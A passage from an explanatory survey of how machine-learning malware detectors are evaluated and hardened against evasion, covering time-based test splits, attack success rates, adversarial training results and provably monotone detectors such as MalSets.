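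Researchers usually test a classifier by dividing the data at random into training and test sets. With malware, this puts members of the same family in both sets, so the detector gets credit for recognising relatives of programs in its training data. Kan and colleagues measured the effect using 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018. With random splits, Drebin had an F1 of 0.85 and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, had 0.84. When they trained both on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, their average F1 scores were 0.50 and 0.49.

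They propose three rules for a realistic test. All training data must be older than all test data. The malicious and harmless inputs in each part of the test must come from the same period. If they come from different periods, a detector can score well by recognising, for example, system functions that Android introduced between the two. The share of malicious inputs in the test must also match the share in deployment. When Kan and colleagues raised that share from 10% to 90%, the F1 of one Drebin detector rose from 0.39 to 0.80, although it was no better at telling malicious apps from harmless ones.

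Our team, with only 1% malware, may need extra malicious files to get a reliable detection rate. It can add them, as long as they come from the same period, and then calculate precision for its own conditions:

precision = s × d ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

where s is the share of malicious files in deployment, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate.

A test over many months produces many results. Kan and colleagues summarise them as the area under time, or AUT:

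AUT = [(P₁ + P₂)/2 + (P₂ + P₃)/2 + … + (Pₙ₋₁ + Pₙ)/2] ÷ (n − 1)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the monthly values of some measure, such as F1, and n is the number of months. AUT is an average in which the first and last months count half as much as the others. If a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 in successive months, its AUT is 0.70.

The same four values in reverse order also give 0.70, so AUT can't distinguish a detector that is failing from one that is improving. Drebin and DeepDrebin have nearly equal four-year averages, but DeepDrebin was better in the second year and Drebin in the third. Both fell from above 0.70 in the first three months to below 0.15 in the last three. A team that retrains every quarter should look mainly at the result for the first three months. Kan and colleagues recommend calculating AUT over shorter periods as well.

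When choosing a detector, the right test uses malware newer than the detector's training data, because that is what attackers will be altering. Pierazzi and colleagues deliberately split their apps at random instead, because with older training data they could not have told whether malware evaded detection through their attack or through natural change. Their concern is reasonable, since McFadden and colleagues' attack succeeded 70.0% of the time on malware from the detector's training year, 78.7% on malware from the following year, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. Using the same files in the clean and attacked tests separates the attack's effect from that of natural change, since any difference between the results then comes from the alterations.

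### Clean and attacked detection side by side

Researchers most often summarise a test under attack with the attack success rate, the share of previously detected malicious inputs that the detector misses once they are altered. This rate measures how much an attacker gains by altering inputs, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of a detector's quality, because it can be low even for a detector that misses most malicious inputs before they are altered.

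Consider a detector C that catches 10% of malicious files whether or not anyone has altered them, alongside detectors A and B from earlier.

| | Clean detection rate | Attacked detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 95% | 10% | 89% |
| Detector B | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| Detector C | 10% | 10% | 0% |

A catches 950 of the month's malicious files before alteration and 100 afterwards, so its attack success rate is 850 ÷ 950, or about 89%. C's rate is a perfect 0%, the same as B's, but C misses 90% of malicious files. It catches no more of them than A under attack and far fewer otherwise, so there is no reason to choose it over A. A detector somewhat like C in Herzog and colleagues' benchmark was never evaded but had an F1 of only 13%.

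The three columns are related:

attacked detection rate = clean detection rate × (1 − attack success rate)

This holds if the attacker does not modify files that the detector already misses. A reader who has the attack success rate and one of the two detection rates can calculate the other, but cannot calculate either from the attack success rate alone.

Reporting only the gain from a defence causes a similar problem. *Closing the Gap* (Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from image classification, where adding random noise to inputs raised accuracy under a strong attack by almost 13% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by almost 30%.

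The clearest way to present the results is to plot clean performance on the horizontal axis and attacked performance on the vertical one. Herzog and colleagues publish such a plot for their detectors, using F1. The further a detector is below the diagonal, where the two scores are equal, the more performance it loses under attack. The detectors worth considering make up the Pareto front. A detector is on the front if no other candidate is at least as good in both conditions and better in at least one. A and B are on the front, but C isn't, because A performs as well under attack and better otherwise. The choice between A and B depends on how likely attacks are and how much harm each kind of error does, which the plot doesn't show.

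The team should make a separate plot for each threat model, because a detector may be on the front against an attacker who sees only its verdicts but not against one who has the full model. The team should also keep any detector that falls short of the front by less than the measurement uncertainty.

### Which malicious files to count

The choice of malicious files can change the attack success rate by more than ten percentage points. McFadden and colleagues test only on malware that all their detectors catch, so that differences in success reflect the attacks. This is sensible for comparing attacks but less suitable for comparing detectors, because it ignores how much malware each detector misses before any attack. In their tests, that miss rate was 63.8% on 2022 malware.

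The rule for labelling malware also affects the miss rate and how strong an attack appears. McFadden and colleagues normally label an app malicious if at least two of the scanners on VirusTotal flag it. When they required four, the miss rate fell to 46.9%, but the same attack's success rate rose from 78.8% to 94.1%. They explain that the stricter labels made detection easier, which improved the attacker's practice detectors and let more malware into the test.

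Averaging monthly rates can also distort the figure. Suppose a detector catches two malicious files in one month but misses both under attack, then catches 100 the next month and misses 10 under attack. The monthly rates of 100% and 10% average 55%, but the attacker got only 12 of the 102 files through, or about 12%. Herzog and colleagues therefore pool the months in the part of their experiment where some detectors catch only a handful of files a month.

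A team can avoid most of these problems by reporting both detection rates as shares of all the malicious files in the test. Every detector then has the same denominator, and files it missed even without an attack count against it.

### Combined scores

Two detection rates and a false-positive rate for each of fifteen detectors make a long table, and it is tempting to reduce them to a single score. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, proposes one for network intrusion detectors:

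Robustness Index = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) ÷ 3

Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless inputs that the detector passes. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless inputs. The index runs from 0 to 1. Alatawi's attack success rate is the share of all altered inputs that get past the detector, including any it would have missed without the alteration. Detector C would therefore score 90% on it instead of 0%.

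Alatawi calculates the first two components on a test set that mixes 230,879 ordinary malicious records with 205,224 altered ones, which makes some of the results hard to interpret. A random forest detected 97% of malicious records on clean data and 65% on the mixture. A simpler method, linear discriminant analysis, detected 43% and 36%. Given the sizes of the two groups, each method detected just under 30% of the altered records. The two were therefore about equally good under attack, and the random forest was more than twice as good without one. Comparing the drops would instead suggest that the simpler method is more robust, and comparing the results on the mixture would suggest that it is much worse under attack.

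The index also gives the same score to different kinds of detectors. On our team's files, with one altered copy added for each malicious file, detector A would score 0.56. A detector with the same false-positive rate that caught 31% of malicious files in both conditions would also score 0.56. Detector B would score 0.88. These scores would be the same for a team under constant attack and a team attacked once in ten years, because the formula and the mixture set in advance how much attacks count. Any other single score would require a similar assumption.

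Alatawi reports the index alongside the separate measures, as a supplement to them. The highest value, 0.98, is for a system that Alatawi trained on examples of all eight attack methods in the test. The attacks targeted a different model, and they changed feature values with no check that real network traffic could produce them. The score therefore doesn't show how the system would do against an adaptive attacker. It is also not strictly comparable with the undefended detectors' average of 0.68, because the system sorted records into three classes (normal, attack and altered attack) while the undefended detectors used only two.

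### How much a test can establish

The 3/n rule for audits also applies to attack trials. If an attacker tries to get 300 detected files past a detector and fails every time, the true success rate could still be about 1%. The rule treats the attempts as independent, so 300 variants of one malicious program provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated programs.

Results can also vary with the random choices made during training. Herzog and colleagues trained each detector five times. Against one detector, the success rate of one attack averaged 76% with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so a single training run could have made that detector look fairly robust or almost defenceless. McFadden and colleagues repeated their experiments ten times and used two training years.

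Even if many attacks on a detector fail, a different attack could still succeed. A new attack needs new trials, unless the detector's design mathematically guarantees that the attack will fail, which is possible for some additive attacks.

### When the detector keeps learning

Many teams retrain their detectors regularly, so altered files may end up in the training data, which makes a test under attack harder to design. In active learning, analysts label a small batch of new inputs each month, usually the ones the detector is least certain about, and the team retrains the detector on them. Herzog and colleagues test this arrangement in three settings. In each, they train the detectors on apps from 2021, use the first half of 2022 for validation, and report results for the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024. They simulate analysts labeling 400 apps a month by using labels they already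 have.

In the setting with no attacker, the detectors receive ordinary apps and learn from them. This measures how well they perform under drift alone, and gives a baseline for judging how much performance a detector loses when it is made robust to attacks.

In one setting, attackers alter the malware that each detector caught that month, but the altered apps are kept out of retraining. The researchers record how many altered apps evade detection and summarise the monthly rates as an area under time. This measures how vulnerable each month's version of a detector is when it has not trained on the attack.

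In the setting where attacks enter retraining, a fully informed attacker alters every malicious app from January 2022 onwards, and the altered versions replace the originals in the pool from which analysts receive their 400 apps. In one variant, the attacker stops as soon as the detector classifies the app as harmless. This can leave the app close to the threshold, where the detector is uncertain and likely to send it to an analyst. In the other, the attacker keeps altering the app until the detector is so confident the app is harmless that it probably won't select it for labelling.

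The last two settings can give very different results for the same detector. Attackers evaded one detector every time when altered apps stayed out of retraining, but it lost only about a quarter of its detections when altered apps could be included. A team that keeps retraining on the apps it receives should therefore not rely on a test of a frozen model, which may make its detector look much weaker than it would be in use.

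The protocol still leaves out some likely situations. It assumes that analysts label every altered app correctly, although the attack is meant to make malware look harmless. It also tests only two cases, no attack and an attacker who alters every malicious app. An attacker who altered one malicious app in twenty would give the detector far fewer examples to learn from, and might get a larger share of the altered apps past it.

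## Training on manipulated examples

The most direct way to improve a detector's attacked performance is adversarial training, which adds altered malware to the training data with the correct label. Lowd and Meek used a simple form of it when they retrained their spam filters on padded spam. Adversarial training can make a detector much harder to evade, but some detectors lose a lot of clean performance, and the protection may not extend to alterations missing from the training data.

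### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average loss, where loss measures how wrong the model is about one input. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A malicious file has a loss of 0.11 if the model gives it a 90% probability of being malicious, and 2.30 if the model gives it a 10% probability.

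Adversarial training replaces each malicious file's loss with the worst loss that an attacker could cause. The aim, which McFadden and colleagues state in this standard form, is to find

min over models f of the average, over training inputs x, of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

where y is the correct label and Δ(x) is the set of permitted altered versions of x. Harmless files stay as they are, since attackers don't alter them. If adding code to the file above could lower the model's rating from 90% to 10%, the file would count as 2.30 instead of 0.11, and training would put much more effort into getting it right.

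Nobody can calculate this maximum exactly for a realistic detector, because the permitted alterations include every workable combination of thousands of code fragments. Researchers instead run an attack and use the worst alteration it finds. An alteration that the attack misses, or that lies outside Δ(x), has no effect on the trained detector. The worst alteration also changes whenever the model changes, so one search is rarely enough.

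### Alter, label, retrain, repeat

In practice, adversarial training is a loop:

1. Train a detector on ordinary examples.
2. Alter malicious training files until they get past the current detector.
3. Add the altered files to the training data, labelled malicious.
4. Retrain the detector on all the data, then go back to step 2 and attack the new version.

The labels cost nothing, because the defender made each altered file from known malware.

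Stopping after one round of training on manipulated examples can leave a detector almost as easy to evade as before. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) hardened random forests against three families of Windows malware. The evasion rate for the DCRat family was 96% before hardening, 90% after one round and 0% after the full loop. In that loop, the attack found 155 new evasive files in each of three rounds and then no more. For the Strab family, the rate fell from 77% to 45% and then to 2%. Each family had only 500 files, and the published percentages imply that about 50 of those were malicious test files. By the 3/n rule, no evasions in 50 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6%. The researchers had also chosen families on which this attack worked especially well.

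Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, also used this loop to harden a model that is one component of a widely used commercial antivirus. The model reads reports of what a program does in an isolated environment, such as which files it writes and which commands it executes. The researchers let attackers add entries to these reports and replace most kinds of entry, but not remove any, because that would have meant rewriting the malware's source code. Before hardening, attackers got 73.8% of malware past the model with up to 1,000 changes per report and 80.2% with up to 2,000. After 15 rounds of the loop, newly trained attackers succeeded 0% and 1.6% of the time at those limits. Accuracy on unaltered programs was 99.0% before and 99.1% after.

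That result is about as good as a defender could want, but it covers a narrow case. The malware came from only three families, which the researchers chose because their malicious behavior doesn't require an internet connection. The final attackers used the same kinds of changes that the model had trained on. The paper also proves that a model resists a given set of changes with probability p exactly when the best possible attacker fails with probability p. A trained attacker's failure is weaker evidence of resistance, since a better attacker might exist.

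Step 2 takes most of the computing time. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues altered the reports instead of the programs, and a full run took 45 hours on average. They estimated that altering and running the programs would have taken about seven years. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that making a realistic altered Android app takes over 200 seconds, or about one second if the defender works on feature lists with known code fragments. Even with that shortcut, one neural network needed about 15 hours for each pass through its training data. *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months* (Lucas, Lin and colleagues, 2024) notes that testing a hardened detector also takes a long time, because it too requires many altered files.

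A team that lacks the computing power for adversarial training may find a lighter defence nearly as good. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) compares adversarial training with a method that uses 82% less computation. Attacks succeeded 28.6% of the time with adversarial training and 34.4% with the lighter method, which detected slightly more malware (93.0% compared with 91.8%).

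### Clean loss plus a constant times attacked loss

The min-max formula counts only the worst version of each malicious file. A defender who also cares about ordinary malware can include both:

total loss = clean loss + c × attacked loss

The constant c sets how much attacked performance matters relative to clean performance. Suppose, for simplicity, that loss is the share of malicious files a detector misses. Detector A misses 5% of ordinary files and 90% of altered ones, so its total is 0.05 + 0.90c. Detector B misses 20% of both, so its total is 0.20 + 0.20c. A has the lower total when c is 0.1 (0.14 against 0.22), B has the lower total when c is 0.5 (0.30 against 0.50), and the two are equal when c is about 0.21. Training can also produce detectors between A and B, and raising c moves the result towards B. Whoever sets c is therefore assuming how much attacks matter, usually without knowing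 whether there are any.

In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) use a loss of this kind for a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware every month. In some versions, the clean loss comes from older files and the attacked loss from altered recent ones, with c set to 0.5 and a small extra term that makes the model represent old and new files similarly. They chose 0.5 because it gave an undefended detector high accuracy on ordinary files, not as an estimate of how likely attacks were, and kept it for the hardened detectors.

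With c fixed, clean performance still depended heavily on which files the researchers altered and by how much. The undefended detector caught 70.3% of ordinary malware. Training on small changes to its input values reduced this to between 66.6% and 69.0%, and training on changes four times as large reduced it to between 57.5% and 60.1%. The researchers also trained on working malware files that a published attack tool had altered. When they altered only the recent malware, the detector caught 70.0% of ordinary malware, and the tool's success rate fell from 12.9% to 5.1%. When they also replaced the older malware with altered versions, the tool's success rate fell further, to 3.2%, but the detector caught only 31.3% of ordinary malware. That version took 77 times as long to train as the undefended detector, while the version that altered only recent malware took about three times as long.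 In this case, it was clearly better to keep plenty of unaltered malware in the training data.

The share of training malware that the defender alters has a similar effect to c. Bostani and colleagues varied it from 10% to 100%. As the share grew, detectors that add up weights became much more robust but lost a lot of clean performance, while neural networks often became more robust with little loss. The researchers recommend starting with a small share and increasing it while measuring both robustness and clean performance.

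### Why clean performance falls, and why it sometimes rises

If a string appears in 30% of harmless apps and 2% of malicious ones, an ordinary weighted-sum detector gives it a negative weight. Adding thousands of altered malicious apps that contain the string to the training data moves that weight towards zero, because the string is no longer a sign of harmlessness in that data. This is the right response to an attack, but if nobody attacks, the detector no longer uses a string that is still informative. It will then produce more false alarms or, if the team raises the threshold to keep the false-positive rate constant, miss more malware.

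Adversarial training can reduce a neural network's performance less than a weighted-sum detector's, because the network can learn to treat a string differently depending on what else is in the app. For example, it can treat a string as evidence that an app is benign only when certain signs of malware are absent. In tests by Bostani and colleagues, adversarial training with gradient-based changes lowered the F1 of a weighted-sum Drebin detector from 86.1% to 72.6%, while a neural network's rose from 88.9% to 89.7%. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers allowed up to 100 changes per app for the weighted-sum detector and 50 for the network.

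The gradient-based changes were also unrealistic, because many of the altered feature lists matched no working app. When the researchers hardened the weighted-sum detector with realistic changes instead, its F1 fell only to 85.1%. They suggest that unrealistic examples create a false overlap between malicious and harmless apps, so the detector loses accuracy by defending against apps that nobody could build.

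Training on realistic examples reduced clean performance less, but in these tests it also protected against fewer attacks. One neural network trained on examples from a realistic attack caught, because of that training, 63.6% of apps altered by the same attack but only 0.3% of apps altered by a different realistic attack. When it was trained on one kind of unrealistic example, the corresponding shares were 59.3% and 48.4%. A defender who wants to preserve clean performance should therefore use realistic alterations, but probably from more than one attack.

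Clean performance sometimes rises for reasons largely unrelated to robustness. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues note that their hardened model had 15 more rounds of training than the original, and that altered examples can make a model less likely to memorise details of its training data. A version trained on gradient-based changes also reached 99.1% accuracy, although attackers still evaded it about 72% of the time. In the study by Jurečková and colleagues, accuracy on the Strab family rose from 90% to 98%, but the family had so few test files that this is a difference of about eight verdicts. Altered examples may also help a detector recognise later malware by reducing its dependence on incidental details, such as filenames, that change between versions.

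### Seven Android detectors after 15 rounds

McFadden and colleagues measured the benefit and the drawback on seven Android detectors, using the 15-round procedure from the antivirus study. They hardened each detector in two ways. One used examples from their own attack, which learns from experience and produces many different altered versions of each app. The other used examples from the older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which produces a narrower set because it always picks the most effective fragment available. They then ran both attacks, with full access to the model, against every hardened detector.

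Training on the varied examples reduced average attack success to 9.9% for the learning attack and 16.3% for the older one, compared with 62.4% and 35.6% after training on the narrower set.

| Attack success after hardening (%) | Varied examples: learning attack | Varied examples: older attack | Narrower examples: learning attack | Narrower examples: older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (weighted sum) | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
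| Sec-SVM (weighted sum, evened-out weights) | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| Random forest | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| HCC (neural network) | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 |
| Average | 9.9 | 16.3 | 62.4 | 35.6 |

The researchers attribute the difference to the variety of the training examples. A detector trained on only one method of evasion can learn to stop that method but remain vulnerable to others, as happened with the random forest, RAMDA and DRMD after training on the narrower set. Training on that set did not help the Drebin detector even against the attack that produced it. More varied examples helped DeepDrebin much less, and HCC remained vulnerable to the older attack whichever examples it trained on.

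The drop in performance on unaltered apps also varied widely. The next table shows F1 on these apps in the first month after training, and the three-year average (the AUT) for detectors that were never retrained.

| Clean F1 (%) | First month: unhardened | First month: varied | First month: narrower | Three years: unhardened | Three years: varied | Three years: narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
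| Drebin | 81.7 | 73.7 | 80.7 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.7 |
| Sec-SVM | 78.7 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 24.7 | 32.2 | 28.9 |
| Random forest | 83.3 | 81.8 | 84.0 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 25.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 24.7 | 29.0 | 28.4 |
| RAMDA | 80.9 | 79.6 | 77.5 | 23.9 | 28.5 | 27.9 |
| HCC | 82.3 | 81.7 | 77.6 | 28.6 | 26.3 | 25.1 |
| DRMD | 76.8 | 65.9 | 71.3 | 36.0 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Average | 80.4 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 27.8 |

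Training on the varied examples lowered first-month F1 by 5.6 points on average, but nearly all of that drop came from three detectors: Sec-SVM lost 17.9 points, DRMD 10.9 and Drebin 8.0. The other four changed by between −1.5 and +0.7 points. The random forest did best overall, losing 1.5 points while attack success fell to 1.9% and 3.7%. A team that judged adversarial training by the average, or by its effect on Drebin alone, might reject it even though switching to another kind of detector would avoid most of the loss in F1.

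Over three years, hardening raised average F1 from 26.7% to 29.5% with the varied examples and to 27.8% with the narrower ones. In both cases, four detectors improved and three got worse. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the extra malware variants help detectors generalise to later malware. But average F1 stayed below 30%, which is poor.

The F1 scores in the tables do not show whether a hardened detector missed more malware or raised more false alarms. The attack success rates cover only malware that every detector caught before alteration, so a team cannot combine them with the F1 scores to work out how much malware each detector would catch under attack.

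### Alterations missing from training

In those tests, attackers used the same code fragments that defenders had used for training. Real attackers can take fragments from any harmless app, including apps published after the detector was trained. McFadden and colleagues therefore repeated the hardening with half of the fragments held back. When attackers had only the fragments available for training, the learning attack succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors hardened on varied examples. The success rate rose to 91.3% once the researchers had given attackers all the held-back fragments, which they did in stages. For detectors hardened on the narrower examples, it rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

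Much of the detectors' apparent robustness was therefore specific to the fragments used in training. This is likely because they learned to discount particular harmless-looking strings, while other strings could still lower an app's score. More varied training examples covered more combinations of known fragments but gave little protection once attackers had enough new ones. The 9.9% average is a fair estimate for an attacker limited to known fragments, but probably far too low for one who collects new ones.

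Training a detector on one type of alteration can leave it with no protection against another. Li and colleagues tested their detectors against attacks not used in training. An attacker who could change the input values directly evaded the detectors trained on altered malware files 100% of the time. Detectors trained on changed input values did no better overall than the undefended detector against the tool that altered files.

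Attackers can sometimes get past a model trained on altered files by making more of the same kind of change. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes adversarial training of Magika, Google's model for identifying file types, whose results help decide which malware scanner examines a file. Training helped when attackers could change about five bytes, but altered files still got through as that limit rose. Training against larger changes reduced accuracy on unaltered files from 99% to 97% for 10-byte changes and to below 90% for 15-byte changes. The paper adds that a determined attacker could train a practice model in the same way and use it to develop new attacks.

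A team that relies on adversarial training therefore has to keep collecting new alterations and repeating the loop, which it can do during monthly retraining. For attacks that only add content, the team can instead choose a detector designed to guarantee that no addition will lower the score.

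## Detectors that added content cannot fool

Adversarial training teaches a detector to discount the harmless content that attackers added in training, so an attacker with new harmless content can often still evade it. Adding content can never lower a monotone detector's score, whatever the content is and however much is added. But a monotone detector also can't use signs of harmlessness to clear legitimate programs, which usually reduces its performance when no attacker is present.

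### Why additions cannot lower the score

Let S be the set of features in a program and A any set of features that an attacker adds. A detector with score f is monotone if

f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S) for every S and every A

where S ∪ A means the original features together with the added ones. If the detector flags the original program, f(S) is at or above the threshold. The score after any additions is at least as high, so the detector flags the altered program too. This argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so even full knowledge of the model and unlimited attempts don't help.

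Suppose a malicious feature scores +3, each harmless feature scores −0.5, and the detector flags any total of 1 or more. If an attacker adds five harmless features to a program with one malicious feature, the total falls from 3 to 0.5 and the program passes. Now suppose that no feature can have a negative score, so harmless features score 0, and that the detector uses the highest score instead of the sum. The program then scores 3 no matter how many harmless features the attacker adds.

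The same change affects legitimate programs. A backup tool might share the risky feature, such as reading and rewriting every file on the disk, and also have six harmless ones.

| Program | Weighted sum | Maximum of non-negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| Malware as written | 3 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) |
| Malware with five harmless features added | 0.5 (passed) | 3 (flagged) |
| Backup tool with the same risky feature and six harmless ones | 0 (passed) | 3 (flagged) |

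Raising the threshold above 3 would clear the backup tool, but the detector would then miss the malware as well.

Every monotone detector has this problem, whether or not it uses a maximum. If a legitimate program has all the features of a malicious one and some others, it looks like the malicious program with content added. A monotone detector must give it at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without flagging the legitimate program too. This happens less often with a larger vocabulary of features, which is more likely to include some string that the malware has and the harmless app lacks. Herzog and colleagues report that the conflict affects 32% of Android malware when detectors use a vocabulary of 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000 strings, and 3% when they use every string in the app.

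### A theorem in two directions

In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) prove a more general result that also covers changes other than additions. They call a detector robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags every version of that program that an attacker could make with permitted changes.

The first direction says that a detector is robust if it meets two conditions:

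1. No permitted change can lower the value of any feature.
2. Raising the value of a feature can never lower the detector's score.

The first condition guarantees that no feature of the altered program is lower than before, so the second guarantees that the score is no lower either.

A detector that meets only the second condition is not guaranteed to resist added content. EMBER, a widely used set of features for Windows programs, includes the proportion of a file's bytes that have each value. An attacker can lower some of these proportions just by adding text to the file. Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that each detector had caught. When the detectors used EMBER features, at least one attack succeeded on 28.5% of the programs against a monotone neural network, compared with 18% against an ordinary one. The monotone network was also less accurate.

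The researchers then chose 40 features that are hard for an attacker to lower, such as the number of imported functions. With these features, no attack got past the monotone network, but its area under the ROC curve was only 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network. An ordinary random forest using the same 40 features resisted the attacks on 98.5% of programs and had an area under the curve of 94.6%, which the researchers considered the best compromise. In this test, careful feature selection therefore provided most of the robustness without any constraint on the model, although the random forest is not guaranteed to resist attacks other than the eight tested.

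The other direction of the theorem is that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone detector that uses reprocessed features. An extreme case shows why: the reprocessing step can run the robust detector itself and produce a single feature, which is 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can turn the 1 into a 0. The rule "flag the program if the feature is 1" is monotone.

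This shows that suitable features always exist for a robust detector, but not how to find them without already having the detector. A robust detector also doesn't have to be monotone in its original features, because an addition that lowers a score from 5 to 4 doesn't prevent detection if the threshold is 1.

Gimenez and colleagues try to learn the reprocessing from examples of attacks. Suppose attackers replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent, CreateFileEx. The first count falls and the second rises, but their total stays the same, so a monotone detector can safely use the total. Their system, ERDALT, searches for such combinations of features and passes them to a monotone network. With EMBER features, it resisted the attacks on 96.0% of programs and had an area under the curve of 93.0%. Adversarial training of ordinary decision trees gave similar robustness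 and a higher area under the curve, 97.6%. ERDALT's guarantee covers only the kinds of change in its training examples, so it has much the same weakness as adversarial training.

### The first monotone malware detectors

Much of the work in building a monotone detector is deciding which features an attacker can change in only one direction. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, did this for some 200,000 features of Windows programs, each either 0 or 1. They dropped features that attackers can easily change both ways, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept imported libraries because attackers can easily add unnecessary ones, but malware usually needs the ones it already imports.

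The researchers had to redefine some features to make them safe. An attacker can easily switch from one packing tool to another, so the researchers replaced the separate feature for each tool with a single feature that is 1 if the program uses any packer. They also reversed the features for digital signatures, so that each is 1 when a particular trusted company has *not* signed the program. An attacker can remove a signature, which changes the feature from 0 to 1, but would struggle to obtain one from Microsoft or Dell. About 100,000 features remained.

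Incer and colleagues trained detectors on older scans and tested them on newer ones, using data on more than a million programs. Averaged over five test dates, an ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.9%. The monotone detector caught 61.9% at a rate of 1.0%. They called this difference of about 13 percentage points "the cost of security", but it reflects both the constraint and the loss of half the features.

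In late 2018, Microsoft began using monotone models in its Defender antivirus, citing this research. It reported in 2019 that they caught less malware overall than its ordinary models, so it ran both kinds and combined their results. One of its three monotone models at the time protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that its other models had missed. Microsoft didn't say how many false alarms that model raised or how many devices the others protected. The figure suggests that plenty of real malware had enough harmless-looking features to get past ordinary models, though some malware writers may have included those features for reasons other than evading detection.

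The account also shows that a feature can stop being safe. Some attackers had obtained trusted signing certificates by impersonating legitimate businesses, and the ransomware LockerGoga carried a valid signature. Microsoft's monotone models ignored signatures. Incer and colleagues had reduced this risk by trusting only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, but that rule fails if attackers obtain those companies' signatures.

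The same idea works for detectors that watch a program run. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* proposes models in which each new line in a program's activity log can raise but never lower the probability that the program is malicious. Malware therefore can't lower its score by performing extra harmless actions, and the detector never has to withdraw a warning it gave partway through a run.

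### How MalSets works

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues propose, is a monotone Android detector that can use strings it never saw in training. It scores an app in five steps:

1. The Drebin extractor lists the app's strings, and MalSets keeps all of them.
2. A general-purpose text encoder from OpenAI turns each string into a list of 3,072 numbers, which reflect the string's wording. This also works for strings that first appear after training.
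3. A small neural network turns each of these lists into 200 numbers, none of them negative. It processes every string separately, so adding one string doesn't change the numbers for any other.
4. For each of the 200 positions, or channels, MalSets keeps the largest number that any string in the app produced.
5. A final layer multiplies each of these maximums by a weight that can't be negative and adds up the results.

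The score is therefore

score = b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₂₀₀m₂₀₀

where b is a constant, each m is the maximum for a channel, and each w is zero or more. An added string can raise a maximum or leave it unchanged. Since no weight is negative, the score can't fall. The guarantee puts no restriction on the text encoder or on the weights inside the small network, so they can be as complex as the task requires.

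Herzog and colleagues built MalSets by changing DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network, one step at a time. The next table shows clean F1 with monthly retraining and the success rates of their random and fully informed attackers. The training data in these tests never included attacked apps.

| Version (%) | Clean F1 | Random attacker succeeds | Fully informed attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
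| DeepDrebin, 10,000 strings | 37.5 | 49.5 | 100.0 |
| Separate processing of each string, then a sum | 40.9 | 66.1 | 99.9 |
| Maximum instead of sum | 45.7 | 48.5 | 99.5 |
| Text encoder, same 10,000 strings | 42.9 | 45.4 | 97.1 |
| Text encoder, all strings | 48.1 | 46.9 | 96.5 |
| Non-negative final layer (MalSets) | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Switching from a sum to a maximum raised F1 by 4.8 points but hardly affected the fully informed attacker. With a sum, harmless strings can cancel malicious ones directly. In DeepDrebin, 28% of malware-related channels were active before the attack and 13% after it. With a maximum, the attacker can't reduce any channel, but an ordinary final layer gives negative weights to channels typical of harmless apps, so the attacker can raise those instead. In the version with a maximum and all strings, 63% of harmless-related channels were active before the attack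 and 71% after it, while the share for malware-related channels stayed the same.

The text encoder lowered F1 by 2.8 points when it could use only the original 10,000 strings. Letting it use every string then raised F1 by 5.2 points, so the benefit came from the new strings. OpenAI released the encoder in 2024, partway through the test period, so it might have had information about later apps. The researchers therefore tried three encoders older than the dataset, and the best version of each reached an F1 between 48.1% and 49.1%.

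Only the non-negative final layer stopped the fully informed attacker, and it lowered F1 by 9.7 points. The same constraint does not work on every network. When Herzog and colleagues applied it to DeepDrebin's output layer alone, F1 fell from 37.5% to 17.5%, and the fully informed attacker still succeeded every time because added strings could cancel the effect of malicious ones in the earlier layers.

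Two of MalSets' design choices matter less to its F1 than might be expected. A version that adds up the non-negative numbers in each channel instead of taking the maximum is also monotone, and its F1 was only 2.1 points lower. A version that uses a fixed vocabulary of 100,000 strings instead of a text encoder had a higher F1, 40.5% compared with 38.4%. But MalSets was better at indicating which of its verdicts were likely to be wrong, and the team does not have to choose a vocabulary.

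### Clean performance before and after the constraint

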